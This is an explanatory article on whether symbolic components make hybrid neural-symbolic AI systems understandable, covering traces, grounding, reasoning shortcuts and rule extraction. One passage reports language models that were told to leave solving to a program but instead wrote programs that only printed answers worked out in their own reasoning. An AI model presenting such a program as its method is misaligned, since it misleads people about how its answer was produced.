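# Whether symbolic components make hybrid neural-symbolic systems understandable

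## Hybrid neural-symbolic systems and what it means to understand one

A hybrid neural-symbolic system is an artificial intelligence system that combines a neural network with a component that works on explicit symbols, such as a logic program, a solver, a set of rules, or a knowledge graph (a store of facts in the form entity, relation, entity). The network handles raw input such as images, sensor readings or text, for which nobody knows how to write good rules. The symbolic component handles knowledge that people can write down, such as traffic law or arithmetic. The field is also called neuro-symbolic or neurosymbolic AI, and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, traces its roots to a 1943 paper in which McCulloch and Pitts described nervous activity as a logical calculus. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, found researchers applying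 the label to methods that are said to offer reasoning and interpretability but have no structured symbolic framework. They reserve it for networks combined with solvers, logical rules or similar machinery.

Much of the interest in these systems comes from the hope that they will be easier to understand than neural networks alone. A modern neural network turns input into output through millions or billions of numerical weights, and no one can read the reason for an output from those weights. If the decision instead comes from a rule, which anyone can read, then reading the rule is supposed to explain the decision.

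*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a car that must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop. A neural network, the *neural front end*, takes the image and outputs a probability for each of several named *symbols*. For one image it might give 0.9 for "red light", 0.2 for "pedestrian" and 0.1 for "green light". The *symbolic component* holds a single rule, that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Applied to those scores, the rule very probably yields "stop". The *trace*, the record of which symbols and rules led to the output, then reads "red light, therefore stop".

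Engineers usually train the front end of such a system on images labelled only with the correct action, because paying people to mark every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive (labels of that kind are called *concept supervision*). So in the usual case, no training signal directly ties the output named "pedestrian" to pedestrians. A programmer chose the name, and training makes the output represent whatever helps the system get the action right.

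### Three designs

The car just described applies its rule every time it makes a decision, and several well-known architectures work the same way. DeepProbLog, a programming language that attaches neural networks to probabilistic logic, adds up the probabilities of all symbol combinations compatible with each possible decision, and a decision that contradicts the rule gets probability zero. Logic Tensor Networks take the most probable symbols and pick the decision that best satisfies the rules under fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. During training, abductive learning runs the rules backwards from the correct action to symbols that would justify it, and trains the front end on those symbols. Once in use, it applies the rules forwards like the others. In all three, the decision is computed from the symbols, so an engineer can inspect them, overwrite a wrong one, and see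 the decision change.

Another family of methods uses the rules only as a training penalty. In the best-known example, the semantic loss, a network outputs the symbols and the decision side by side, and the penalty grows as the network puts more probability on symbol combinations that contradict the correct decision. (The penalty is the negative logarithm of the total probability on combinations that fit the correct decision.) After training, the engineers can discard the rule. As Marconato and colleagues write, "K plays no role during inference", where K stands for the prior knowledge. The car would still show a pedestrian score and a stop decision, but no rule would compute the decision from the score. The car could also break the rule. Only a penalty of exactly zero in training excludes that, and even then the car might break the rule on new images.

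The two designs can be hard to tell apart from outside because both, when trained to the optimum, give front ends that comply with the rule. They differ in what is left to inspect. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) claim that keeping the symbolic component explicit lets a person still see how the predicted symbols contribute to the result.

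In the design that has spread with large language models, the model either translates a problem from ordinary language into a formal program (*autoformalization*), which a solver then runs, or looks up facts in a knowledge graph and answers from them. For instance, a model might turn a written traffic code into constraints for a solver. d'Avila Garcez classes combinations like these as "hybrid systems", separate from the tighter integration in which logic shapes the network itself.

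A formal program is readable and its output follows from it, but the answer may have been worked out before the program was written. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling problems, logic puzzles and block-stacking plans. The prompt told each model to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85% of attempts, the model still did some of the solving in its preliminary reasoning text, trying out values and ruling them out, often until it had a complete answer. Most of the programs then computed the answer afresh, which made the earlier work redundant. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 copied all or part of the answer from the reasoning text, and 47 of those only printed an answer they did not compute, so reading them does not explain why the answer is what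 it is.

### The claim of transparency

Proponents of hybrid systems differ in how much they claim for them. D'Avila Garcez says the field must eventually deliver "safety via verifiable descriptions of network modules" and trust through explainability, which is a goal more than a report of success. He proposes to reach it through *knowledge extraction*, in which an algorithm produces a symbolic description of a trained network and researchers measure how closely the description matches the network's behaviour. He calls extraction the main bottleneck and describes it as "a daunting task, if not impossible" for networks the size of large language models.

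*Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, a systematic review by Michel--Delétie and Sarker, says that critics fault neural models for their lack of transparency, "but symbolic systems do not have this issue". This is fair for a small rule set on its own, but a system does not necessarily keep that property when a neural network supplies the facts to which the rules apply. The same review later grants that neuro-symbolic systems are not always interpretable. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, claims that symbolic representations are "human-understandable by construction" and that an auditor can step in at them before the system acts, for instance by checking the amount of a refund before a customer-service system pays it. Yang concedes that an opaque computation, such as a neural network, produces the values in these representations.

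The most careful version of this claim comes from Marra and colleagues, a working group at a 2026 workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation. They hold that neuro-symbolic models can typically count as interpretable by design when the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meanings to the symbols. Their paper lists the second condition as one of the field's two major challenges, alongside the amount of computation that symbolic reasoning requires. Read strictly, then, the claim applies to a system only after someone has solved one of the field's main open problems for it.

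Others are less sure that adding symbols helps by default. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) argues that interactions between the two parts can make a neural model's opacity worse. It proposes explaining the symbolic part with established automated reasoning tools and the neural part separately, which is easier because the network now does a smaller task. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Zhang and Sheng (2024) sorted 191 studies by explainability and put 74 in the lowest class, 110 in the next and only 7 higher. They conclude that the gains are "less evident than imagined". They graded the systems by reading their designs, not by experiment, and their standard is severe. One system that reasons with explicit rules over learned visual concepts is in the lowest class because nobody can inspect the network that produces the concepts. The stop-rule car would probably be there too. The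 tally therefore reflects how much importance the graders gave to the neural front end at least as much as any failure of the rules.

### Faithful, comprehensible, grounded

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "transparent", which covers at least three properties. Each has its own definition and its own test.

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately describes what produced the output. Its *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They also argue that researchers should test a model's "inherent interpretability" as they would test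 an explanation added afterwards, rather than take it on trust.

User studies cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users do better with it because they learn to distrust answers with odd highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers. Researchers instead use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem. Hybrid systems that apply their rules at run time have an advantage because their trace records the symbolic computation they actually performed. As Marra and colleagues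 point out, however, the trace does not explain how the network arrived at the symbols.

An explanation is *comprehensible* if reading it improves a person's performance on new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces this idea to the AI researcher Donald Michie, who distinguished three grades of machine learning in 1988. Weak learning improves the machine's predictions. Strong learning also expresses the result in explicit symbols. Ultra-strong learning conveys the result to people in a form that measurably improves what they can do. Most claims about readable rules go no further than strong learning. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tests for ultra-strong learning by having people study an explanation briefly and then classify new material. Experimenters compare their average accuracy with that of people who had no explanation. A beneficial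 explanation raises accuracy, but an explanation can also lower it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) adopts a definition that applies the same idea to comparing two models, where the more comprehensible model is the one that people apply to new samples with fewer mistakes. For the car, experimenters would show people the rule and a few traces, then ask them to predict what the car will do in streets they have not seen.

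A symbol is correctly *grounded* if it is consistently linked to the things it is supposed to stand for. For example, "pedestrian" should be active when pedestrians are in view and inactive otherwise. A front end that misses one pedestrian in fog has made a *perception error*, but its symbol may still have the right meaning. A *reasoning shortcut* is a deeper failure, in which the system has learned a systematically wrong meaning but still gets the final answers right.

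The car can have any two of these properties and lack the third. Suppose the front end has learned to activate the "red light" symbol for both red lights and pedestrians. Every stop decision is still correct, because the rule treats the two symbols the same way. When someone steps into the road, the trace reads "red light, therefore stop". This trace is easy to follow and faithful, since the red-light symbol did trigger the rule, but it describes the street incorrectly. Marconato and colleagues show that reusing these symbols can be dangerous in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light if there is no pedestrian. When a person is in the road, the pedestrian symbol stays off, so the vehicle drives on.

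Suppose the symbols are sound but the rule was used only as a penalty during training. The screen shows "pedestrian" at 0.9, there is a pedestrian, and the car stops. A passenger who sees the stop rule, which the manufacturer prints underneath, will understand it at once and probably be satisfied. But the part of the network that outputs the decision might be responding to the brake lights of the car in front. If so, the displayed reason is true of the street but did not cause the stop.

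A system could also apply its rules at run time and have correctly grounded symbols, but use several thousand rules instead of one to cover every junction type and exception in the traffic code. The trace for one decision may run to hundreds of steps. Although the trace records the whole symbolic computation and every symbol's name matches its meaning, a safety engineer who has studied it for an hour may be no better at predicting the next decision. The workshop group's condition about bounded reasoning guards against this.

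Of the three properties, comprehensibility has the most obvious test, but researchers seldom run it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI of all kinds. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in terms the search could detect, and 128 of those had carried one out, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share is surely higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and so missed papers that describe a user study only in the main text. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had tested with users. The tests were not always good, since 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many asked little more than whether participants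 found the output explainable. Some researchers who ran no test said their method was explainable by design and so needed no experiment with people.

There is less evidence for neuro-symbolic work in particular. Michel--Delétie and Sarker reviewed 54 papers from 2021 and 2022, all but two of them about interpretability, and name five that included user studies. They add that researchers also often do not assess whether their explanations match the actual decision process, so a reader has to study the method in depth to find out.

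## What a logic engine's trace explains

A hybrid system that applies its rules at run time can produce a trace that is faithful to the symbolic part of its computation. In DeepProbLog and similar systems, that computation is a weighted sum over all the ways of reading the input:

p(y | x; K) = Σ_c p(y | c; K) · p(c | x)

Here x is the raw input, for instance two images of handwritten digits. The letter c stands for one complete reading of the input, with a value for every symbol ("the first digit is 3 and the second is 4"), and p(c | x) is the probability the neural front end gives that reading. K is the knowledge a programmer wrote down, in this case that the answer is the sum of the two digits. A possible answer is y, and p(y | c; K) is the probability of that answer if the reading is right. For addition this is always 1 or 0, because two digits have only one sum. Σ_c means that the system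 adds up the products of these two probabilities for all possible readings.

Suppose the front end takes the first image for a 3 with probability 0.9 or a 5 with probability 0.1, and the second for a 4 with probability 0.8 or a 2 with probability 0.2. That makes four readings:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability of the reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 7 |
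| 3 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 9 |

Two readings give 7, so its probability is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and "3 and 4" supplies 97% of that.

The system multiplies 0.9 by 0.8 because it assumes that the two symbols are independent given the images. According to *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), DeepProbLog shares this assumption with two similar languages, NeurASP and Scallop, so there are dependencies between symbols that none of them can represent exactly, however powerful the network. The assumption is harmless for two separate images, but it could cause an error in the car with the stop rule. Suppose a red blur in the dashcam image is certainly either a traffic light or a pedestrian in a red coat, and the front end gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. The probability of stopping should be 1, but under independence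 the chance that neither is present is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the trace would include a 25% probability of driving on that nothing in the image supports. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a modelling choice, and that other neuro-symbolic methods represent symbols jointly.

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, wrote the digit adder in two lines of code. One line declares that a network maps an image to a digit from 0 to 9, and the other defines addition. To answer a query, the system first works backwards to find the rules and symbols that could matter. In their example, the images show a 0 and a 1 and the query is whether they sum to 1, so the system drops the digits 2 to 9. It then runs the network on the images to get the remaining probabilities, rewrites the rules as one logical formula, and compiles it into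 a form that is efficient to evaluate. Finally, it replaces every "or" with addition and every "and" with multiplication, which produces an arithmetic circuit with the network's probabilities at the bottom and the answer at the top, here 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Someone who reads this circuit learns which readings contributed to the answer and by how much. The circuit also shows how sensitive the answer is to changes in the probabilities. In the first example, moving 0.01 of probability from "5" to "3" would raise the probability of the sum 7 by 0.006. But the record begins at the number 0.9, so it does not explain why the network read the first image as a 3, whether because of the two open curves or some quirk in how the training images were scanned. It also cannot show that "3" means three, since a system can learn to add correctly with the wrong meanings attached to its digits.

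### Finding an error and correcting it

Traces are most useful when an answer is wrong. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, give an example from CLEVR, a dataset of questions about pictures of simple objects. They prompted Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to list the objects and their properties, and a program worked out the answer from the list. One question asked for the material of a green cylinder the same size as a yellow metallic cube. The system answered "rubber", but the cylinder was metal. The list showed that Gemini had misread the cylinder's material, which is hard to make out in the picture. If Gemini had answered the question directly, the same wrong answer might have come from picking the wrong cylinder or misjudging its size, and a written explanation from the model might not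 have described what it really did.

A trace can also show that the fault is in the rules. Another example comes from CLUTRR, a dataset of short texts about families with questions about how two people are related. The front end extracted the relations correctly, but the program could not derive an answer from them, so retraining the network would not have helped.

Someone who finds a wrong symbol can overwrite it and run the rules again. Suppose the second image in the addition example is really a 2, so the answer should have been 5. A person who sees "3 and 4, therefore 7" can compare the trace with the images and set the second digit to 2. The rules then give 5 a probability of 0.9 and 7 a probability of 0.1. This fixes one case, but the network will still misread similar images. Marra and colleagues suggest also using the correction to train the network. In some architectures, even the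 single correction can fail because the symbols' scores carry information beyond their names.

The person also has to be able to judge whether the symbol is right. Stein and colleagues tested this on a system that names a plant from the margin, shape and texture of a leaf. They asked people recruited online to classify the same leaves. Agreement on texture was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Someone who found "smooth" in the trace would therefore have no good reason to change it to "glossy".

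People have less reason to look at the trace when the answer is correct. In another CLEVR picture, a system trained with Scallop misread a large blue sphere as small but answered correctly, because the program happened to ignore the sphere. This system had the right symbols for only 14% of the CLEVR questions that it got right and the prompted Gemini system got wrong. The share is probably higher across all its correct answers, since these were questions on which another system had failed. Even so, checking traces only after wrong answers would miss many wrong symbols.

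### More derivations than anyone can read

Eight pairs of digits add up to 7, and a reader could check them all. But *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt, 2024) uses the four-digit example 1720 + 2196 = 3916. There are 3,917 pairs of numbers with that sum, and the front end gives nearly all of them at least a tiny probability. Across all sums, two N-digit numbers have 10^(2N) possible readings, or a hundred million for four digits.

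One remedy is to show only the most probable derivation. This would summarise the first example well, since "3 and 4" accounts for 97% of the answer's probability. Maene and colleagues explain that one derivation usually dominates towards the end of training, as the network's probabilities approach 0 or 1. However, a trained network can still be unsure about an unusual input, which is often when someone wants an explanation.

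Suppose the front end gives the first image 0.55 for "3" and 0.45 for "5", and the second 0.55 for "2" and 0.45 for "4". The most probable reading is "3 and 2", at about 0.30, which adds up to 5. But "3 and 4" and "5 and 2" have about 0.25 each and both add up to 7, so the system answers 7 with a probability of about 0.5. A trace with only one derivation would have to pick one of two equally good ones, and either would contain a digit that the network itself thought less likely. The honest explanation is that the system was unsure about both images and 7 was the sum on which most of the possibilities agreed. (Logic Tensor Networks, which settle on the most probable symbols first, would answer 5.)

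Computing the full sum also takes a lot of computation. The general problem, *weighted model counting*, is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of truth values that satisfy a formula. Maene and colleagues illustrate it with the formula "(a or b) and (not b or c)". Four of the eight combinations of a, b and c satisfy it, and with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25 for the three symbols, the total is 0.475. With 30 symbols there would be over a billion combinations. Exact weighted model counting is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, whereas problems in the more familiar class NP only require deciding whether a solution exists. No known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Even approximating the total with guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

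These are worst-case results, and the structure of a particular task can make it much easier. *A Fast Convoluted Story* (2024) describes an exact method for integer arithmetic that can add 50-digit numbers. General-purpose methods handle far fewer digits. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on digit addition. DeepProbLog took about half a second per training example with two-digit numbers and timed out with three-digit numbers. The paper's own exact method handled four-digit numbers, at about six seconds per example. It fixes one symbol at a time and checks whether the remaining symbols can still affect the outcome. If the target sum is 7 and the first digit is a 9, for example, it discards all ten possible second digits at once.

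Faster methods approximate the sum, which affects what a trace can contain. Scallop can keep only the k most probable derivations, but k does not determine how much probability is discarded. Valentin and colleagues' method can stop early and report a lower and an upper bound on the answer's probability, so a trace from that search could include how much probability it leaves unexplained. On eight-digit numbers, only this version of their method finished, and its accuracy averaged 72% but varied widely between runs. A third method, A-NeSI, trains another neural network to predict the inference result. On eight-digit numbers it was about as accurate and more than 50 times faster. But the answer then comes from a network again, and even the explanations A-NeSI can output are a network's predictions, so they lack much of the trace's value.

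### Reasons shorter than the solver's run

Some symbolic components search for a solution instead of adding up probabilities. Marra and colleagues note that solvers can handle problems with millions of variables, which no human could. A complete log of such a run would faithfully record the solver's steps, but nobody would learn much by reading it.

A shorter explanation is possible without the log. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* uses *minimal unsatisfiable subsets*. To explain an answer, an algorithm assumes that the answer is false and looks for a set of symbols that contradicts this assumption but would not if any symbol were removed. In one example, a network reads six handwritten bits and a rule checks whether the first binary number, 000, is greater than the second, 101. It is not, and two bits are enough to show why. Whatever the other four bits are, the first number starts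 with 0, so it is at most 3, and the second starts with 1, so it is at least 4.

The paper also describes a Pacman puzzle in which a program computes the shortest path that reaches a flag and avoids all ghosts. To explain why the path is not shorter, one can remove the ghosts one at a time. If removing a ghost does not shorten the path, that ghost is not part of the explanation.

A conflict set identifies symbols that are sufficient for the answer under the rules, which is often what a person wants to know. It does not show the steps the solver took, and an answer may have several conflict sets. In the binary example, the three zeros of the first number also form a minimal conflict set, because zero is not greater than anything. Many people would find that reason more natural, but the algorithm looks for the smallest set and returns the two leading bits.

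The method then partly explains the front end too. For each symbol in the conflict set, it searches for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the network's reading, whatever the values of the other pixels (or, in a weaker version, as long as they change only a little). In the binary example, only two of the six images need this search. It identifies pixels that are sufficient for the network to read a bit as 1, but not what the network detects in them. In experiments on several reasoning tasks, the explanations were smaller than those for purely neural systems. The method requires each symbol to come from its own input, which holds for the bits but not for a dashcam image from which one network reads every symbol.

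### Rules extracted from a trained network

In all the systems so far, rules help compute the answer. Rule extraction, a form of the knowledge extraction that d'Avila Garcez proposes, instead derives rules from a trained network. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe one such method, NeSyFOLD, for image-classifying networks. It runs all the training images through the network and records how strongly each filter (a small pattern detector) in the last convolutional layer responds. It converts each response to "on" or "off" with a threshold, and a rule-learning algorithm then finds rules that predict the class from these values. A raw rule might classify an image as a kitchen if filter 54 is on and filter 3 is off. To make the rules readable, another algorithm compares the image regions that activate each filter with hand-labelled objects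 and names the filter after the best match. This yields rules such as "it is a bedroom if there is a bed and a pillow and no sink".

That rule looks like the car's stop rule, but the original network never applied it. The network used the full strength of every response, which the threshold discards, and "bed" is only the best available label for whatever the filter detects. Sawant and Krejčí conclude that extracted rules often approximate the boundary between a network's decisions without describing its internal computation. They report a similar concern about transcoders, which are simpler networks trained to imitate one layer of a larger network. A transcoder can predict that layer's output by a different mechanism, and may then fail on unfamiliar data.

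Engineers can also replace the network's final layers with the extracted rules. A trace of those rules is then faithful, because the rules produce the output. But it explains a new system, which may make different decisions from the old one.

*Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) compares the performance of a network called MLLP, whose units are soft versions of "and" and "or", with that of the rules produced by rounding its weights. Over 12 standard datasets of tabular data, the network had an average F1 score of 0.87 and the rules 0.84. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The gap was larger on some datasets. The rules scored 0.74 against the network's 0.83 on a chess dataset, but 0.75 against 0.69 on a dataset about bank marketing.

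These scores measure how well each model predicts the right answer, and only indirectly how often the two agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time could disagree on as many as 20% of cases if they err on different ones. The rate of agreement matters more to someone who wants to use the rules to understand the network.

Bizzaro and Daniele designed their models so that the extracted rules agree with the trained model on every input. In MLLP, the two can disagree because the network computes "and" by multiplying. If two conditions each have a truth value of 0.7, the network's result is 0.49, which rounds to false. The rules round each condition to true first, so their result is true. Bizzaro and Daniele instead use Gödel logic, in which "and" takes the smaller value and "or" the larger. The result in this example is then 0.7, which gives true whether rounding happens before or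 after. They cite a proof that the order of rounding doesn't matter for any formula, as long as no value is exactly 0.5. Their rules scored 0.85 on average, slightly above the rules extracted from MLLP but below the 0.89 of an ordinary neural network.

The guarantee covers only the logical layers. In another experiment, Bizzaro and Daniele put a neural front end below these layers and trained the whole system to tell from images whether X had won a game of tic-tac-toe, using only the games' results as labels. In 4 of 30 training runs, the version that learned an "or" of several "and" conditions found a completely correct formula for winning. However, the front end's three outputs had no names during training, so Bizzaro and Daniele had to look at which images activated each output before they could name the outputs "X", "O" and "blank" and read the formula.

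## When a learned symbol does not mean what its name says

In most hybrid systems, unlike Bizzaro and Daniele's, a programmer names the symbols before training. Checking what each symbol stands for is just as necessary in these systems, but much easier to forget.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) that programmers would call a procedure UNDERSTAND and then half believe that it understood something. He called such names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested calling the procedure G0034 instead, to see whether its author could still persuade anyone that it understood.

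In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol could have a meaning of its own. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese characters, never to anything outside the dictionary. Logical rules have the same problem, since they relate symbols only to other symbols. The car's stop rule would work equally well with G1 and G2 in place of "pedestrian" and "red light". Harnad proposed a hybrid solution, in which neural networks learn to recognise categories from sensory input and the names of those categories become the basic symbols.

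A neural front end connects each symbol to images, but they may be the wrong images. Marconato and colleagues point out that people expect names and meanings to match because they do in logic programming, where the programmer who names a symbol also writes the facts that use it. In a trained system, the symbols that a programmer meant for the left digit of a sum may end up representing the right digit.

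*Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that causal diagrams are no more interpretable than neural networks. In its example, the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The diagram looks very easy to understand because someone has given its five nodes familiar names. If an algorithm had learned the same diagram from data, the nodes would have names like X1 and X2, and someone would have to work out what each one stood for, much as researchers now do with the parts of a neural network.

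One reply is that a person can trace a decision step by step through a decision tree but not through a neural network, and that this traceability has some value even if some labels are wrong. This seems right, but it concerns faithfulness, and the post's argument is about grounding. Another reply is that engineers can define how a symbol relates to the input. This works for "speed above 50 km/h", which an engineer can connect to the speedometer, but not for "pedestrian". The system has a neural front end only because nobody can write that definition.

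### Shortcuts as unintended optima

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give a formal definition of a reasoning shortcut. Training adjusts the front end p to maximise the average log-probability that the whole system gives to the correct answers:

L(p) = (1/|D|) Σ log p(y | x; K)

As before, x is an input, y is its correct answer and K is the set of rules. D is the training set, and the sum runs over all its examples. Let C be the symbols that the front end outputs, and G the facts they are supposed to report, such as whether there really is a pedestrian. The front end is a reasoning shortcut if two conditions hold:

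L(p) = max L  and  p(C | X) ≠ p\*(G | X)

The first condition means that no front end the network could learn would score higher. The second means that the learned symbols do not match the facts (p\* is the true distribution). A shortcut is therefore an optimum of the training objective that the engineers did not intend.

The first condition separates shortcuts from perception errors. A front end that misses pedestrians in fog will sometimes lead to the wrong action, which lowers its score. Engineers can improve it with more training or more foggy images. A shortcut already has the best possible score, so more training on the same task has no error to correct.

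### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

The stop rule is simple enough that we can count the shortcuts by hand. Its two symbols, "red light" and "pedestrian", give four situations: an empty road, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. The correct action is "go" when the road is empty and "stop" otherwise.

Suppose the front end always turns the same situation into the same pair of symbol values. To get every action right, it must turn the empty road into "neither", since that is the only pair for which the rule gives "go". But it can turn each of the three stop situations into any of the three pairs that give "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that predict every action perfectly, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts. These are four of them:

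| Situation | Intended | Always "red light" | Swapped | Always both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Red light only | red light | red light | pedestrian | both |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | both |
| Red light and pedestrian | both | red light | both | both |

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general formula:

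number of perfect mappings = Π_y |S_y|^|S_y|

S_y is the set of symbol combinations for which the rules give the answer y, |S_y| is its size, and Π_y means multiplying the terms for all possible answers. For the car this is 3³ × 1¹ = 27. The formula assumes that the training set covers every situation and has no wrong labels, so the 26 shortcuts don't come from bad data.

If the car only ever has to obey this one rule, a shortcut does not make it less safe, because its actions are all correct. A shortcut can become dangerous when someone reuses the symbols with a different rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. With the "always red light" mapping, it drives on when a person is in the road.

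Of the 27 mappings, 15 make the ambulance drive on in at least one of the two situations with a person in the road. Another 8 never do that, but they make it wait at red lights when nobody is crossing, which defeats the purpose of the emergency rule. The remaining 4 give the right behaviour, and one of them is the intended mapping. The other three are still wrong about something (one reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, for instance). Their mistakes make no difference under these two rules, but they could if a third rule were added.

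Adding new symbols can also go wrong. If engineers later train the same car to stop at stop signs, the front end may build on a "red light" symbol that was already wrong and learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing. Formal verification has a similar weakness. A tool might prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on. If that symbol is off when a person is in the road, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for them.

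### Four causes

Whether a task has shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the training objective and the functions the network can learn.

The rules matter most. Suppose the car had to output a number instead of an action, adding 2 for a red light and 1 for a pedestrian. The four situations would then give 0, 2, 1 and 3. Each number would come from only one pair of symbols, so the count would fall from 27 to 1. The stop rule has shortcuts because it gives the same answer for three different pairs. It is useful for the same reason, since a driver needs to stop in all three cases.

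Training data can leave room for shortcuts even when the rules are fairly strict. Suppose a digit adder has only two kinds of training example, 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and reads each image separately. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and both sums would still be right. Counting the intended reading, 60 readings give the right sums, because there are 6 ways to split 5 into two digits and 10 ways to split 9. Adding the example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the adder to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 3 + 5 = 8 then forces it to read 3 and 2 correctly, so only the intended reading remains.

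More data would not help the car, because the training set already covers all four situations. But if no training image showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the front end could map that situation to any of the four pairs, including "neither". The number of possible mappings would rise to 36, and with 9 of them the car would not stop for a pedestrian crossing at a red light.

The standard objective rewards only correct answers. If the system also had to reconstruct the image from its symbols (along with a record of style, such as handwriting), it would do badly with any mapping that gives two different situations the same symbols, such as "always red light". For the car, this would leave 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect mappings, including the swapped one, because a system can reconstruct a picture of a pedestrian from the symbol "red light" as long as it always uses that symbol for pedestrians.

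Finally, the count depends on what the network is able to learn. One network that reads a whole dashcam image can make any symbol depend on anything in the picture. A network that reads one digit at a time has much less freedom. Consider the *exclusive or* of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network that sees both bits at once has 16 perfect mappings. If the same network has to read each bit separately, only two are left: the intended one, and one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. With three bits and the question of whether the number of ones is odd, the counts are 65,536 and 1. (Flipping all three bits changes the answer, so that shortcut disappears.)

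The effect is even larger for the sum of two handwritten digits. When one network reads both images together, the number of perfect mappings is 79 digits long. When the same network reads each image separately, there is only one, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums, and each sum fixes one digit. This remedy is hard to apply to the car because one part of the network would have to process only traffic lights and another only pedestrians, and telling the two apart is what the front end was supposed to learn.

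### What the theorems establish

If the rules give the same answer for two different symbol combinations, and nothing restricts what the network can learn, no amount of training on answers can guarantee that it learns the right symbols. Marconato and colleagues also report a 2024 theorem that, unless the rules allow exactly one symbol combination for each answer that occurs in training, a network can get every answer right while its error on the symbols, measured by log-probability, is unlimited.

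Switching to another architecture does not remove these shortcuts. The count covers shortcuts that always give the same symbols for the same situation, and these are the same for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks because all three agree with the rules once the symbols are certain.

Front ends can also be unsure about the symbols. In systems based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of perfect mappings is perfect too, so two perfect mappings are enough for there to be infinitely many mixtures. For a pedestrian alone in the road, the front end might be certain of "pedestrian" and give "red light" a probability of 0.5. The rule gives "stop" either way. (Because of the independence assumption, DeepProbLog can represent this mixture but not a half-and-half choice between "pedestrian only" and "red light only".)

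If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, any front end that reaches the maximum score has the right symbols. This holds for probabilistic logic, and for fuzzy logic with suitable operators, provided that each input fully determines the facts and the facts determine the answer. Engineers therefore only have to rule out a finite number of mappings.

Real front ends do not reach the maximum score, so it also matters how accurate the symbols must be when almost all the answers are right. A theorem from 2023 addresses this for systems in which the same network reads k inputs separately, provided the rules give different answers for k copies of one symbol and k copies of another, as addition does. The error rate on symbols is then at most on the order of the kth root of the error rate on answers. For sums of two digits, the bound allows a system that gets 1% of the sums wrong to misread roughly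 10% of the digits, up to a constant factor. If the rules don't meet the condition, a system could misread every symbol and still get every answer right.

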